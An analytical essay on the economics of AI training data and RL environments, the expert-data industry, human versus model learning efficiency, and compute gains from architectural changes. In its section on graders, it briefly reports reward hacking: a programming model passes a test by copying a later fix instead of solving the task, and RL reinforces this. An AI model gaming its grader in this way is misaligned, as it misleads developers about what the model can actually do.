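OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT agent, according to SemiAnalysis. At $20,000 each, they cost several million dollars in total, a tiny fraction of its compute budget. Training on tasks can cost more than buying them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task in one training run. Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic explains why a badly made task can waste money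 even if its price is low.

Developers need many tasks per skill because what a model learns from one task carries over only weakly to others. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says each skill requires hundreds of experts or more to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up grading rules. He points to job listings for work as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files.

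### How RL turns compute into data

RL produces training examples that no person wrote. In the common form, it works like this:

1. The model attempts the same task many times, for instance 64.
2. The grader scores each attempt.
3. Training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.
4. The improved model makes a new set of attempts, and the cycle repeats.

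Developers can also save the successful attempts and train other models on them, as they would on web text. Most of the compute goes into searching for good answers, which the grader picks out.

The search works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, they get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. A group of 64 contains at least one success 73% of the time when the success rate is 2%, and 6% of the time when it is 0.1%. At a rate of one in a million, the developer would need a million attempts on average to find a single success, which would cost $7.5 million at Mechanize's $7.50 per attempt.

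Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Developers reach this rate by first training the model on expert examples. They also mix easy and hard tasks, so that the model can learn enough from the easy ones to start solving the hard ones, and they may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

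The grader matters as much as the task. A programming model can pass a test without working out the fix itself, for example by looking up the real fix in a later version of the code, and RL then reinforces the cheating. But when the grader is sound, RL can push a model past its human examples, because the grader rewards whatever works, even if an expert wouldn't have thought of it.

### How large the industry is

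Mercor, one of the biggest suppliers of expert data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report on Mercor's financial documents. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and by June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million in new funding in November at a valuation of $20 billion and claimed a network of more than five million experts. Revenue at Snorkel AI, a smaller rival, rose from about $20 million a year to a rate of over $350 million in twelve months, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

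Together, Mercor and Snorkel were earning about 6% of what Anthropic alone spends on compute, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at close to $40 billion a year. The supply of experts also responds quickly to demand, unlike the supply of memory chips. Money and willing experts therefore don't seem to be the bottleneck. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hard part was quality control: managing the experts, making sure they don't hand the work to a chatbot, and testing whether each grader can be cheated. That takes experienced staff, who are harder to add than contractors.

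### Whether data explains how fast laggards catch up

Patel concludes more broadly from this that recent progress has come mostly from better data and rather little from better methods. His evidence is that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can send questions to a leading model and train on the answers, but it can't see the leader's training tricks or small improvements in architecture. If those drove progress, he argues, catching up would take longer.

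The inference is weaker than it looks because Patel's list of things that rivals can't copy contains only small tricks, and the large ideas have spread freely. Epoch AI notes that companies with the most compute developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which other developers then replicated. Mechanize could take its figure of 64 attempts per task from the training run of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, because the details were public.

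The speed of distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, also doesn't show whether progress comes from better data or better methods. If a company improved its model with a better learning algorithm and the same data, the model's answers would get better, and a rival could train on them just as easily as if the improvement had come from better data.

People who follow Chinese AI also disagree about how much distillation matters. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes it as one part of the much broader use of synthetic data. Interconnected argues that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback, and that some Chinese developers don't need distillation. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now strong enough to serve as the teacher model, so developers don't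 have to use a closed American one.

Better evidence for Patel's view, which he doesn't mention, is that laggards buy the same data as the leaders. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American vendors sell Chinese developers roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data. The Chinese developers reportedly choose products that OpenAI and Anthropic have already bought, which saves them the cost of finding out which ones work. The leaders sometimes pay four or five times the price for exclusive rights, so they evidently think the data is worth keeping from rivals.

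The evidence supports Patel's view that data is a major driver of progress, but it doesn't show that methods matter little. The measured efficiency gains don't settle how much methods matter, because Forethought thinks a large part of those gains may come from better data. The catch-up record is also a poor guide to a radically different architecture, since it comes from years in which everyone used much the same one. A rival could distil the new system's answers, but that wouldn't enable it to learn as efficiently.

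### Coverage: work that nobody has recorded

Programming and checkable mathematics have the most data. Public code often comes with tests and a history of bugs and fixes, and vendors also buy private code from companies. Many mathematics problems need only an answer that a computer can check, with no environment. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks was already falling. Even in programming, though, tests show whether code works but little about whether it is well designed.

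Routine office work is catching up, as vendors build copies of common software. Long projects are harder. If a project takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes only 0.6% of its attempts without a mistake. That is well below the success rate environment builders want, and each attempt uses far more compute than a short task. Human examples are scarce too, because people seldom publish the months of decisions behind a finished product.

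Tacit expertise, the knowledge that people use at work but don't write down, poses a similar problem. Foody says that models lack knowledge of how professionals do a task and how a particular company does it, and that each of more than 800 American occupations includes work on which nobody has yet evaluated models. He has a commercial interest in filling this gap, but the gap is plausible. This expertise could be recorded quickly if everyone cooperated. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in a job, wearing cameras and recording their screens, would supply about 300 years of experience in four months. For now, many companies refuse to share such data with AI developers because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Three hundred years of experience may also be too little for present methods, since Forethought's argument assumes that AI will by then learn from as few examples as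 people do.

Robotics is the clearest case of missing coverage. The largest open collection of recordings of robots performing tasks holds 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. That is less than two years of one person's full-time work. To make more recordings, a person usually steers a robot through a task such as folding a shirt while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. A model then learns to predict the next movement. Companies also film people doing housework and have them wear sensor gloves. Simulation helps with some skills, and the robotics company Figure used it to teach its robot to walk.

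Robots could collect their own data while doing paid work, but they need a lot of data before anyone will pay for their work. Cheaper compute would allow more simulated practice but do little about the shortage of real demonstrations. A method that could learn a task from a few hours of demonstrations would ease that shortage directly.

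## Measuring how much less data and compute people need than models

People can learn new tasks from a few hours of practice, so some researchers expect that a much better learning method exists. But the size of people's advantage over models depends on what one counts, and the evidence that people need less data is much stronger than the evidence that they need less compute.

### Counting the words

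In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which he says adds up to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train the strongest models and calls the gap close to a millionfold.

The count for people is about right. Eighteen years with 14 to 16 waking hours a day contain 92,000 to 105,000 waking hours. At 2,000 words an hour, that is 184 to 210 million words. At three quarters of a word per token, 200 million words is about 270 million tokens. The millionfold gap is at the high end, since it would require a training set of about 270 trillion tokens. The growth trend in training sets implies 58 trillion tokens for 2026, about 220,000 times the person's total.

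Published counts of children's language exposure are similar or lower. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a range of 100,000 to a million words a month. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, uses 2 to 7 million words a year. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, and *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses an older figure of 30,000. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, recorders worn by 84 toddlers picked up an average of 17,267 adult words a day, ranging from about 4,000 to 34,000. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) gives 32,000 a day from conversation, but half of those are the person's own words.

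| Source of the rate | Rate | Words by age 18 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | 2,000 an hour | 184–210 million |
| Brysbaert and colleagues | 32,000 a day | 210 million |
| *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* | 30,000 a day | 197 million |
| *Growing Up in a Digital World* | 17,267 a day | 114 million |
| *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* | 13,000 a day | 85 million |
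| *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* | 2–7 million a year | 36–126 million |
| Frank | 100,000–1 million a month | 22–216 million |

Reading adds to these totals. Frank estimates that a literate 20-year-old could have taken in 400 million words, which would reduce the gap to about 110,000-fold. For a child at the bottom of his range, the gap would be about 2 million-fold. Brysbaert and colleagues also calculate that someone who did the impossible and read 16 hours a day from birth would have read 2.1 billion words by age 20, still about 20,000 times fewer than the model was trained on.

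Popular comparisons often use older models. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, says a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. If a person takes in 2 to 7 million words a year, that is 184 to 644 billion words, about the size of the training set for GPT-3, a 2020 model. For a training set of 58 trillion tokens, the figure would be around 10 million years.

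### Driving and controlling robots

Patel also points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that even counting the 16 years of physical experience before that, the teenager needs 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours, so his ratio implies that the companies used 90 to 900 million hours of driving, but he gives no figure for their data. The companies also need their cars to be safer than a teenage driver, so the cars and the teenager are not learning to the same standard.

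Comparing how people and models control robots is more convincing. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, as *Foom & Doom 1* notes. Models still can't do complex, open-ended work with robots, although Patel says companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations. Since the person and the model can control the same robot, poor motors or cameras don't explain the difference.

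### Whether evolution gave people a head start

Evolution shaped the brain before birth, so counting only what a person sees in one lifetime may leave out most of the training. Frank lists this as one possible explanation for the gap. Infants might be born with some knowledge of objects and people, or with brain wiring that lets them acquire it quickly.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins. But its 3 billion letters need only two bits each, which comes to about 0.75 gigabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters (Patel's guess for current ones) would take up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Evolution therefore can't have specified the brain's connections one by one.

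Evolution could still have supplied some knowledge in compact form. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* estimates how much information a person learns in acquiring a language, and the genome could hold that amount 500 times over. Children have to learn their vocabulary, since it differs between languages, but the estimate shows that useful knowledge can take up very little space.

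Patel also replies that a head start from evolution would explain only why pre-training takes so much data. Pre-trained models still need hundreds of experts for each new skill, while an educated adult can learn a new programming language without being taught by a hundred professors.

He thinks evolution mainly found a good set of learning targets and settings. If so, the instructions for an efficient learner fit in less than a gigabyte, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build one. But evolution found those instructions by testing designs on countless animals over a very long time, and researchers can't infer from the genome's small size how to find them faster.

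### What the senses add

Patel estimates that sight, hearing and the other senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues use a conversion that gives a similar result, counting an image as roughly 30 tokens of text and each second of video as one image. At that rate, sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years would come to 11 billion tokens. They note that models often use hundreds of tokens for an image, and at 300 the total would be about 110 billion. A 58-trillion-token training set would then be 500 to 5,000 times as large as a person's total, instead of 220,000 times.

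Against this, Patel says that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra sensory data can't be what makes people smart. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than his 200 million tokens. But a blind person still hears and touches things, and a deaf person still sees. Their abilities show that people can do without one particular sense, but the senses together could still contribute a lot. Patel also gives no count for deaf people, and a deaf child in a signing family may take in as much language as a hearing child.

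Children also learn through conversation, often about things in front of them. Hearing simpler sentences is probably not the main benefit. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, notes that parents don't usually tailor their speech precisely to a child's level, and that training models on simple text first doesn't improve them. The effect of taking part in the conversation is harder to test, because the best archive of children's conversations is too small to train a large model.

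### How much more a model knows

A large model knows far more facts than any one person, including many languages and the details of medicine, law and programming. Some of its extra data is needed for that breadth. If it knew as much as 1,000 people with no overlap in their knowledge, it would be fair to compare its training data with the 270 billion tokens those people took in together, and the model would have used about 220 times as much.

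A better test is to give models a child's amount of data and see whether they learn what children learn. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) did this for forming English questions, using 8.5 million words of speech to children, near the low end of what American children hear by age three. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Children aged three to five mostly follow this rule. The networks instead preferred questions that followed the order of the words, a kind of mistake that children very rarely make.

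The networks may even have had an advantage, since models of this kind usually go over their text several times. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) found 3 to 10 passes in most of the studies it reviewed, while an infant hears each sentence once. But the networks had only text to learn from. The result shows that breadth doesn't explain the whole gap, but not how many times more data the networks would have needed.

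### Learning from examples in a prompt

Trained models can also learn from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. An adult learning a new skill already has decades of experience, so it is arguably fairer to compare the adult with a trained model reading a prompt than with a training run. On tasks that models can learn this way, most of the gap between people and models disappears.

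However, models need a huge amount of training before they can learn from a prompt, while children learn the rules of a new board game after hearing far less language. Models also lose what they learn from a prompt once the text is removed. And developers wouldn't pay for practice tasks if a few examples in a prompt could teach the same skills equally well.

Frank's 2026 study tested whether learning speeds up with experience. He used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age^κ. A κ of 1 means each hour of language counts the same at any age, and a higher κ means later hours count for more. The fitted values of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 11, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 2,000, compared with 2 if κ were 1.

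Frank then trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' κ was about 1. The difference between children and models is large, but some of it may come from children getting better at speaking rather than at learning words, and small models may not represent today's best ones. If the difference holds up, the human advantage grows as the child learns, rather than staying a fixed multiple.

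### How far a larger network could close the gap

Larger networks need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain is very large. Patel gives it 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, against his guess of 5 trillion parameters for current models. The scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β allows a calculation of how much a larger network could help:

1. A compute-optimal model reaches the lowest loss for its compute. Since compute is proportional to N × D, a 1% larger network and 1% more data must reduce the loss equally. This happens when α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
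2. The error from limited size is therefore β/α times the error from limited data, and the two together are (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. In an infinitely large network, the error from size is zero. The error from data can then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss gets worse.
4. The error from data is proportional to 1/D^β, so the network can reach the same loss with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data.

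Hoffmann's constants before rounding (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849) give a data saving of 8.5 times. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues (α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) gives 7.1 times, and Patel says about 10. The saving doesn't depend on A, B, E or the size of the original model. Under the refit, a network 20 times larger, roughly the size of the brain in Patel's comparison, would need about a quarter of the data.

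The saving is larger for models trained on more text than is compute-optimal. For example, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Under the refit, its error from size is 0.082 and its error from data is 0.032, so an infinitely large network could match it with about 33 times less text. Even a 33-fold saving would only reduce the gap from 220,000-fold to over 6,000-fold.

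The derivation assumes that the formula holds for very large networks trained on very little text, where the evidence for it is weakest. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five of Hoffmann's runs that had very few tokens per parameter. Some of these runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that its own formula failed when the training set shrank to about 20 million tokens. The calculation also assumes a single pass over the text and an unchanged training method.

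Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using 200 million tokens of web text, the same number Patel gives for a whole childhood. With the usual settings, larger networks eventually got worse because they memorised the text. The team fixed this with up to 30 times more weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. They could then estimate the loss of an infinitely large network by extrapolating from networks of four sizes between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

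| Method, with 200 million tokens | Data saving over the best ordinary training |
|---|---|
| One network of 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times |
| One infinitely large network (estimate) | 2.29 times |
| Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, with averaged predictions | 3.75 times |
| Infinitely many infinitely large networks (estimate) | 5.17 times |

These savings aren't directly comparable with the 7.1, because the baseline training already used several passes and large networks. But the experiment supports the conclusion that larger networks can save a lot of data without coming close to explaining human learning. A different way of learning would have to account for most of the gap.

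Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much developers could gain by training ever larger networks on a fixed 300 trillion tokens. The gain was equivalent to at most 100 times more compute-optimal training, but achieving it required 100 to 1,000 times more compute.

### Comparing compute

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does. His main method was to estimate the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities, which gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He also scaled up from parts of the brain whose function AI can already approximate, such as the visual cortex, and used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. He thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, with less than a 10% chance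 that more than 10^21 is needed.

Eighteen years is about 6 × 10^8 seconds, which the table below rounds up to 10^9. It compares the resulting lifetime totals with the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4.

| Brain's computation per second | Computation while growing up | Grok 4's training compute, relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 500 times as much |
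| 10^17 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 times as much |
| 10^21 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP | 2,000 times less |

So the brain may need 50,000 times less compute than a large training run, or possibly more than such a run. Much of the uncertainty is about which details of the brain's chemistry and signalling matter. Carlsmith also warns that his figures are for computers big enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and that a method more efficient than the brain's might need less compute.

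Multiplying the per-second figure by the length of a lifetime adds further uncertainty. Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to run a system with the brain's abilities, and training one can take far more. One image classifier he mentions uses about 10^10 FLOP per image but took about 10^19 FLOP to train. The brain learns while it runs, so a lifetime total is a reasonable guess at its training compute if the per-second figure includes learning. In ordinary networks, learning from a token takes only three times as much compute as reading it. The totals also leave out the compute used by evolution, and Grok 4 and a young adult have different skills, so the factor of 500 isn't a compute-equivalent gain.

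On the middle estimate, the brain's advantage is a factor of 500 in compute and 220,000 in data. The estimate implies that the brain performs about 4 × 10^15 operations for every token of language a person takes in, although many of them go into seeing and moving. Chinchilla used about 4 × 10^11 per token. People may therefore learn from little data partly because they do so much computation on it. A machine that copied this would need less data, but not necessarily less compute.

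### Whether a brain-like learner would suit present chips

People reach adult abilities from a few hundred million words and ordinary experience, so a physical system can do this. Carlsmith's estimates make it likely, though not certain, that a machine could do so with less compute than today's largest training runs. Researchers can't work out how to build such a machine from the brain's example or from these estimates. Byrnes regards the human cortex as proof that a much better learning algorithm exists, but says nobody knows how it works. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's layers do, and the simulations based on them are still toy models.

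At its peak speed, one H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, which matches Carlsmith's middle estimate. Memory is a bigger problem. According to a comment on Byrnes's post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a model with 100 trillion synapses would have to move about 10^14 bytes per second, while a high-end gaming card can move 10^12. One model would therefore need 100 such cards to supply data fast enough. Storing one byte per synapse would take 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 1,250 H100s.

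Byrnes apparently replies that the brain doesn't store that much information, so a program could be much smaller. The commenter answers that fast, energy-efficient circuits are usually not compact. If the commenter is right, a brain-like learner would run short of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest part of today's AI chips, long before it ran short of compute. Byrnes's guess that a single gaming card would be enough is therefore right only if the method saves memory as well as compute.

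## Measuring what earlier changes of architecture gained

The brain suggests that a much better learning method is possible, but the best evidence of how much researchers can gain by redesigning a network comes from the last time they replaced the dominant design. Until about 2017, the strongest language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and keep what they have read in a memory of fixed size. The transformer then took over within a year or two. Estimates of the compute it saved range from a factor of 7 to a factor of more than 1,000, largely because the saving depends on the scale at which one measures it.

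### Estimating the gain from published models

To measure a compute-equivalent gain directly, researchers compare two designs in four steps:

1. They train the old design at several sizes and record the compute and loss of each run.
2. They do the same with the new design, on the same text and with equally careful tuning.
3. They subtract the loss that no model can avoid (E in the scaling law) and fit a curve to the remaining, reducible loss of each design.
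4. They pick a loss, read off the compute that each design needs to reach it, and divide.

Such experiments are expensive at large scale, so Ho and colleagues used models that others had already trained. They collected over 400 and, for the 231 with the necessary information, compared losses on Wikipedia text and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They then tested about 90 versions of the scaling law. Extrapolating their rate of improvement from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods were worth 22,000 times more compute, but no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large. The conference version of the paper gives a wider range for the halving time, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

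To isolate the transformer's effect, they assumed that it lowers the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. In their fit, the loss falls so slowly with compute that the older designs would need 7.2 times more compute to match that reduction (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). Because gains multiply, they calculated the transformer's share of the total gain on a logarithmic scale and got about 20%, or nearly two years of progress in methods.

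Assuming a fixed percentage forces the gain to be nearly the same at every scale. It is 6.6 times for a budget of 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 times for 10^25, so the estimate can't show whether the transformer's lead grows with the size of the training run.

### Training old and new designs side by side

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first measured smaller improvements by ablation, which means removing or replacing one component and measuring how much more compute the model then needs. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

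| Change | Gain in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Adjusting parameters with the AdamW method instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 times |
| Encoding word order with rotations instead of fixed waves | 1.44 times |
| Using the SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Changing how the learning rate falls during training | Less than 1.05 times |

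Multiplying the gains from improvements measured one at a time overstates their combined gain. Reversing four of the post-2017 changes at once meant the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55 times. For the whole path from LSTM to modern transformer, multiplication predicted a gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. A new architecture that combines several published tricks could fall short of its advertised gain in the same way.

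The team then trained LSTMs and transformers with roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Models at both losses are very weak, giving the correct token an average probability of about 0.5% and 1.2% once the unavoidable loss of 1.9 is added back. But the gap in compute more than tripled within the range of the experiment.

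Reversing the four post-2017 changes to the transformer hardly affected how fast the loss fell as compute grew. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the 2017-style one, compared with 0.067 for the LSTM.

### Why a gain can grow with scale

Suppose the old design has a reducible loss of a1·C^(−b1) and the new one a2·C^(−b2), where C is training compute. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs some larger amount C′:

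a1·C′^(−b1) = a2·C^(−b2)

C′ = (a1/a2)^(1/b1) · C^(b2/b1)

Dividing C′ by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (a1/a2)^(1/b1) · C^(b2/b1 − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b2 is larger, the gain grows with C as long as the fitted curves hold.

A small difference between b1 and b2 is enough to make the gain grow with C. For example, if an old design has a1 = 7.94 and b1 = 0.05, and a new one has a2 = 12.02 and b2 = 0.06, the gain is 10^(−3.6) · C^0.2.

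| Compute used by the new design | Its reducible loss | Compute the old design needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.32 | 4 × 10^15 FLOP | 0.4 times |
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.00 | 10^18 FLOP | None |
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.76 | 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 times |
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.50 | 10^24 FLOP | 10 times |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.38 | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 25 times |

A researcher who tested the new design with 10^16 FLOP would reject it, and one who tested it with 10^18 would see no reason to switch, but a developer using 10^23 would get ten times more from the same machines.

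The constants that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer imply that the gain from switching to the transformer grows as C^0.33, where C is compute, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The gain works out to about 14 times at 10^16 FLOP and about 1,400 times at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they use for 2023. Their own figure for 2023 is about 1,300 times.

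### How much past progress came from scale

Gundlach's team put the total gain in methods up to 2023 at 3,360 times. They split it into three factors:

- **352 times** from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, trained by an early rule that made networks too large for their data.
- **3.7 times** from Hoffmann's correction of that rule.
- **2.6 times** from everything else they counted.

The first two gains grow with training compute and together make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For someone training with 10^16 FLOP, all the innovations together would have given a gain of only about 20 times. Measured progress also depends on which architecture is used for comparison. If developers keep scaling up one unchanged mixture-of-experts transformer, its gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2 times.

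The evidence for a growing gain is good within the tested range, but the figure of 1,300 is much less certain, because the 2023 budget is about 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM runs in the experiment. If the true difference between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain falls to 485 or rises to 35,860. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as large transformers, which could make the gap look wider than it is. But the experiment used passages of only 128 tokens, too short for the transformer to benefit much from its access to distant text, which could make the gap look narrower.

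Gundlach's team estimated a gain of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. Ho's team used a doubling time of about six months for physical compute. Combined with a doubling time of eight months for improvements in methods, this means that effective compute doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, a gain of 77 times was worth about 21 months of overall progress, and a gain of 7.2 times about 10 months. So even if everyone had adopted it overnight, the biggest architectural change on record would not have brought several years of progress.

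If researchers had kept scaling up LSTMs and discovered the transformer only in 2023, the same extrapolation implies that efficiency would have risen 1,300-fold at once, equivalent to about three years of overall progress. A design whose advantage grows with scale causes a bigger jump the later it is found, because more hardware is available by then. This is the best historical argument for a sudden jump, although it relies on the least certain number in the study.

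Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* agrees that many past improvements worked better at scale. It treats this as weak evidence that past rates are a poor guide to future ones, and says this could count for or against a software intelligence explosion.

### Mixture-of-experts models and rivals of the transformer

Most changes since 2017 have kept the transformer and made part of it more efficient. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many subnetworks (the experts) and sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier comparisons that this at most halves the compute needed for training. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, allows for a threefold reduction because DeepSeek-V3 added refinements that those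 comparisons left out.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. It attributes DeepSeek-V3's efficiency to mixture of experts, a more compact form of attention and lower numerical precision. The two models also differed in data and skill, so the elevenfold difference isn't a compute-equivalent gain, but it shows that a developer can combine several modest savings into a large reduction in chip-hours.

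Mixture of experts doesn't save memory. All 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 have to be loaded, whichever experts process a token. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of more than eight H100s. Newer methods that add experts as models grow might produce a gain that rises with scale, but Gundlach's team did not resolve that question.

State-space models depart further from the transformer. Like an LSTM, a state-space model carries a summary of fixed size from token to token, though its design lets chips process many tokens in parallel during training. It avoids attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones. How much this saves depends on the length of the text:

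- A transformer layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, so passing one token through it takes about 24d² operations.
- Attention takes about 4d more operations for each earlier token. In a text of T tokens, the average token has T/2 tokens before it, which makes 2dT operations.
- Attention therefore adds T/(12d) to the cost of the rest of the layer.

In a network 10,000 numbers wide, attention adds 10% to the computation at 12,000 tokens, doubles it at 120,000 and multiplies it by eleven at 1.2 million. A state-space model would therefore save little computation in pre-training on short documents, but a great deal when an AI agent works through a long record. It also needs less memory, because a running transformer stores data about every earlier token. However, a state-space model loses details that don't fit into its summary of earlier tokens, so hybrid models combine state-space layers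 with a few attention layers.

Transformer designers have gained part of this advantage themselves. According to Byrnes, the original design used too much memory to be practical for more than fairly short texts. A 2019 variant of attention fixed this but reduced quality somewhat, and later variants, including the one in DeepSeek-V3, recovered most of the lost quality.

Attention that uses less compute doesn't by itself make the loss fall faster as compute grows. Several of the earlier studies that Gundlach and colleagues review found that changing the architecture hardly changed the scaling exponent, or slope. The same was true of diffusion language models. One of the reviewed studies found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs in modelling speech. The step from LSTM to transformer is thus the one clear case of an architecture changing the slope, and researchers who announce a second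 need fitted curves to support it, not just puzzle scores such as those reported for small recurrent reasoning models.

### Why estimates of yearly progress differ twentyfold

Later estimates of progress in methods are much higher than the 2024 one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the yearly gain at about 6 times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, puts it at 16 or 60 times, depending on how one averages the data.

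| Estimate | Period or data | Measure of skill | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | About 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | One scale fitted to all the benchmarks | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Average of about ten benchmarks | 16 or 60 times |

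The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The first covers only pre-training. The other two use benchmark scores, which also rise when developers add reinforcement learning or let a model reason at length before it answers. MIRI's compute figures generally leave out reinforcement learning and this longer reasoning, so recent models appear to use less compute than they do.

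The estimate is also sensitive to which models are used. To convert benchmark scores into compute, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* needed models that differed in compute but not in method, and it had only twelve, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The estimated yearly gain is 4 times using only the Llama 2 models and 20 times using only the Llama 3.1 models.

MIRI used a simpler method. For each level of skill, it found the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. Depending on the line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 30,000 a year. The median factor is 16, and the weighted average is almost 60. The author's best guess is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

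MIRI's number also measures how fast others catch up, rather than how fast the leaders advance. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in its data to reach one of the skill levels, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because anyone had invented a tenfold improvement that week. Followers can also distil stronger models, which the leader can't do when it reaches a new level.

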